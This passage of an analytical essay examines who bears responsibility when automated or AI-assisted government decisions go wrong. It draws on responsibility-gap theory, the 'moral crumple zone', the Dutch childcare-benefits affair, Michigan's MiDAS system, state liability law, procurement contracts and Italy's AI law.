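Often some responsibility is still left unassigned. If 300 families lost their rent support because of a careless test, the team leader's fault seems too small for the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people think somebody should bear and the amount anyone can fairly be given. One of his examples is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

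For the remaining cases, Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would monitor its structure and could clearly be blamed if they let a known defect persist. They need both independence and knowledge, which conflict somewhat because the people who know an office best tend to depend on it. In the housing office, an overseer would need the error figures, the power to stop the tool, and a superior other than the manager whose budget relies on the tool.

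Thompson admits that this adds another person to those involved in the decision. It also does not help people whom the office has already refused. But an inquiry that names nobody makes the reform harder. He criticises the September 11 commission for this. It blamed a general "failure of imagination", so readers could not tell from its report which posts to redesign.

### Errors that nobody could foresee

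Unlike Thompson's problem, in which too many people contributed to the refusal, the responsibility gap that Matthias described in 2004 arises when nobody has enough control over what the machine does. Normally the manufacturer is responsible if a machine departs from its specification, and the operator is responsible if it works as specified, because the manual tells her what it will do. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

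Matthias's argument is weaker for most government tools. The housing office's models stay fixed between updates, so the office can test them. It also doesn't need to predict a particular error to be responsible for running the risk. If tests show that 7% of summaries omit something relevant, the office can expect about 70 such summaries in the next 1,000, and it chooses whether to keep using the tool. Matthias partly concedes this when he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning.

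An agency can also answer for an error when no individual is at fault, by reopening the file, giving proper reasons and paying what it owes. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini found that across the legal systems she compared, the public body is responsible for the decision and for choosing, configuring and managing the tool behind it. Under Estonian law, the authority remains responsible for the parameters it gives the system, and choosing an algorithm that is too opaque can itself breach official duties.

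Da Silva would object that an explanation does not necessarily establish who is to blame or provide redress. That is true, but people accept that some harms are nobody's fault, as when a storm destroys a house despite everyone's reasonable precautions. The objection is stronger when an agency claims an error was unforeseeable but never ran the test that would have revealed it.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that an AI system cannot be responsible for a decision, because responsibility in a bureaucracy relies on people who want to avoid penalties. An operator can rewrite whatever an AI system responds to, so deleting the system does not punish it. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is shifted to a machine and lost, and they blame such arrangements on how institutions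 design their procedures and choose their tools.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a more pessimistic result, a proof that accountability in groups of people and AI agents is impossible under certain formal conditions. The two positions are compatible. If the proof is right, an agency that wants to remain accountable has to organise its work so that at least one of those conditions does not hold.

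### The nearest person takes the blame

A person can also be held responsible for a decision they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people behind it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned a minor fault into a major accident by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they believed there was too much water in it. The control room did not show the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe was clogging and had kept the reactor running, but newspapers blamed human error.

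*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, the nurse who was supposed to catch the error is blamed, while the provider disclaims responsibility for the consequences. An interviewee for *Fault Lines* (2026) described a near miss in a British public body, where a social worker had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and noticed that the summary described something completely different. Had she not read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan, and the social worker could have been blamed because the plan carried her name.

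Operators do make mistakes, as Elish accepts, so the moral crumple zone can also become an excuse. An agency can check whether the error was particular to the caseworker by giving the same file to others under the same time pressure. If eight out of ten also miss the hospital letter, the summary and the workload explain the error better than caseworker 17's character does. If only she misses it, a conversation about her work is reasonable. Schmitz and Bryson give a related test, which is whether the person held accountable has real discretion as well as something to lose. People in a moral crumple zone lack that discretion.

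### One refusal, five possible faults

Suppose the housing office refuses a woman's late claim even though a stay in hospital gave her a good reason for the delay. Any of five faults could have led to the same refusal letter.

| Fault | What happened | Record that reveals it | Party it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | Since January the law has accepted hospital stays of any length, but the manual still demands two weeks | Dated versions of the law, the manual and the tool's instructions, and the name of whoever had to update them | The agency's policy unit, or the central body that controls the rule |
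| Bad data | A hospital database gave the wrong discharge date | The source and time of each item, and any request to correct it | The body that supplied the data |
| Model error known to the provider | The model skips letters scanned sideways; the provider noted this in June and told no customer | The provider's dated list of faults and its notices to customers | The provider |
| No time for review | Each caseworker had to finish 60 files a day | Targets, staffing decisions and viewing times for the whole team | The managers who set the target |
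| Ignored warning | The screen warned that nobody had opened one document, and the caseworker dismissed the warning | The warning as it appeared, the click, and how often such warnings are false | The caseworker |

The last column gives only a starting point, since one more record can show that someone else was responsible. The provider may have emailed a notice in June that the agency's IT department never read. The applicant may have enclosed a letter with the correct discharge date, in which case the office should have noticed that it conflicted with the database. If 19 of every 20 warnings were false, the caseworker had learned to dismiss them, and whoever designed the screen is responsible for that.

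Faults can also coincide. Suppose the model skipped the letter and the workload left the reviewer no time to find it. The provider could argue that a proper review would have caught the error, and the managers could argue that a working tool would have made the review unnecessary. Neither is a good defence, because each relies on a safeguard that someone else was supposed to supply. Thompson's point about substitutes also applies here, since accepting both excuses would leave nobody responsible.

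An audit trail supplies the facts for such disputes, but only law and contracts assign duties. The provider's list of faults proves that the provider knew about the sideways letters in June. Whether it had to tell the office depends on the contract. For high-risk systems from December 2027, it also depends on Article 20 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to correct a system that breaches the Act and inform the agencies that use it. The viewing times show that caseworker 17 hardly looked at the file, but employment law determines whether that justifies a warning.

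The office owes the applicant a correct decision in all five cases, whoever is at fault, and she should not have to wait for the fault to be found. Finding it still matters afterwards, because each fault has a different remedy, and retraining the caseworker would fix at most one of them.

### Who answered, who lost a post and who paid

Several of these faults occurred together in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair. The tax administration accused parents of fraud and often demanded a whole year's benefit back because they could not prove a small part of their costs. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this harsh reading of the law until October 2019. From 2013 a self-learning model selected applications for checks, and non-Dutch nationality could raise the risk score. In 2017 one of the tax administration's lawyers warned in a memo that the administration had treated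 a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act.

A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in public and reported in December 2020. It blamed the tax administration, the cabinet, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, though Mark Rutte, the prime minister, led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law largely protects the state from prosecution for its public tasks.

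The state pays each recognised victim at least €30,000. The data-protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality and €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist. These fines mostly moved money from one part of the state to another. Ferrari Zumbini credits a judge with inferring the discrimination from the overall pattern of cases, but the authority's investigation is the better-documented source.

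Private contractors played a larger role in Michigan. From October 2013 the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, built and supported by three companies, to detect fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked. If a claimant didn't reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment.

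The agency later reviewed the findings from the system's first two years. Of 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the benefit of human involvement, but a person's involvement did not make a finding reliable.

Claimants fought for years over who could be sued. A federal suit named the companies and individual officials. In 2019 an appeals court refused, at that stage, to give the officials immunity from the claim that they had denied people a fair procedure. In a separate case, Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for breaches of its constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million on top of earlier refunds, so taxpayers bore that cost regardless of the companies' role.

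The red health codes in Henan led to disciplinary action but little else, and no court reviewed them. In June 2022, the disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that officials had arranged for 1,317 bank depositors to receive red codes without justification. One official lost his posts, another was demoted, and three received formal demerits. Ferrari Zumbini overlooks these sanctions in writing that the scandal led to no administrative accountability. In Wang's view, the outcome made the data-protection law seem more or less powerless against the state.

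Individual blame was appropriate here, because the officials knew what they were doing and could have refrained. But the depositors were left without an answer, since punishing five officials explained little about why the system let them change a stranger's code without medical grounds. Chinese agencies typically hire technology companies to build and maintain such systems, according to Wang.

### State liability and contracts

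Most legal systems make the public body pay first. In Germany, the constitution transfers liability for a breach of official duty from the official to the state, which may recover the money from the official only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. China's State Compensation Law has a similar rule, and also allows recovery from organisations that an agency entrusted with its powers. *Automated Decision-Making in Administrative Penal Matters* (2025) examines whether Slovakia's law on damage caused by public authorities can cover incorrect procedures by AI systems.

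This arrangement suits automated errors well, because the victim does not have to work out which of the many people involved was at fault. But an unlawful decision does not always lead to compensation. In English law, unlawfulness alone gives no right to damages, so a court can quash a refusal without awarding anything for the months the applicant spent in debt.

Whether the agency can recover its costs from the provider depends mainly on their contract. Ferrari Zumbini reports that Dutch public bodies use standard clauses that require suppliers to be transparent, provide documentation and allow human intervention, and that leave ultimate responsibility with the buyer. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, Sill (2026) likewise wants agencies to be accountable for their vendors' AI as well as their own.

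A Chinese model contract shows how little such a document may offer the public. The Beijing Lawyers Association published it in October 2025 as part of a guide to government AI projects, which agencies may use or ignore. The contractor must log how it processes data and hand over the logs on request. It also carries out a trial run, and the agency must organise expert reviews and acceptance tests. If the agency fails to do so, or raises no objection within a reasonable time afterwards, the product counts as accepted. A contractor that breaches the contract must remedy the breach when notified. If it does not, the agency can end the contract and claim against the contractor.

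The contract also counts hacking and computer viruses as force majeure, events outside anyone's control that excuse a party from performing. A provider could rely on this clause after an attack that better security would have prevented, even though the contract also requires it to protect the data. The provider must pay if its product infringes somebody's copyright, but no clause deals with a citizen who loses money because of a wrong decision.

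Limits on a provider's liability can matter as much as its duties. Suppose the provider knew about the fault with sideways letters but did not report it, and this led to 900 wrong refusals. The office cannot claim the benefits themselves as a loss, because it owed them anyway. But reopening each file costs it €150, or €135,000 in all. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fee of €60,000, the public pays more than half of that cost. An agency should therefore insist that the contract set a deadline for reporting known faults and lift the cap if the provider misses it.

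The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It gives injured people a claim against the manufacturer. They must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

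This would rarely help the housing applicant. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so if she went six months without a benefit of €420, she could not claim the missing €2,520. She might have a claim if she lost her home and developed depression that a doctor diagnosed, provided she could link the depression to the defect. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made fault easier to prove in other claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

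### Platforms that the local office cannot change

An office with a contract can at least enforce it, but many local offices have none because they must use a platform that a higher authority runs. China's October 2025 guidelines make this the general rule for governments at county level and below. Police in Zhuhai, for example, had a duty to decide on a traffic fine but could not adjust it because the province controlled the software.

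In Matthias's account of ordinary machines, the operator takes over responsibility because the manual gives her control. A local office that cannot correct the rule, see the error figures or switch off the tool has not received that control, so responsibility for those matters ought to remain with the central operator. The office is still responsible for what it can do, such as reading the file, departing from the result where the law permits, and reporting errors.

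Spanish law comes close to this division. Law 40/2015 attributes automated acts to the public authority even if no official took part. It also requires the authorities to name in advance which body is in charge of the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and which body people should challenge. An applicant then has one place to complain, and the bodies can settle any remaining questions between themselves. A similar rule for auxiliary tools would be easy to write and most useful where the office that signs the letter did not choose the software.

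### Italy's "solely responsible" official

Article 14 of Italy's AI law leaves the person who decides "solely responsible" for the measure. Ferrari Zumbini values the phrase because it guarantees that a natural person is always responsible. Under this rule, an official cannot excuse a refusal by telling the applicant that the computer made it, and no agency can treat its software as the author of a decision.

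Taken literally, however, "solely" would make caseworker 17 responsible for all five faults in the housing case, including the one the provider concealed from her. It would also give those who choose tools and set workloads less reason to be careful, since they could expect somebody else to bear the consequences. That reading is hard to reconcile with Ferrari Zumbini's own finding that automation widens the responsibility of public bodies.

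Other Italian law also rules out holding the official solely responsible. Article 28 of the Constitution extends the civil liability of officials to the state, and officials are personally liable to citizens only for intentional or grossly negligent acts. Article 14 itself requires agencies to take technical, organisational and training measures. A national law also cannot cancel the duties that the EU AI Act places on providers.

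A more sensible reading comes from Italian administrative law, which already assigns every procedure a *responsabile del procedimento*, the official in charge, whom citizens can contact and who must ensure the file is complete. If "solely responsible" means that only a person can hold this position, never software, the rule settles who must answer first. Before anyone disciplines the official or makes her pay, courts could still ask whether she had the time, information and authority to decide.

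The text does not require that inquiry, so a court or disciplinary board could still hold her responsible on the basis of her signature alone. Parliament could have avoided this risk by leaving out "solely", or by adding that the agency remains responsible for choosing the tool and for the conditions in which officials use it.
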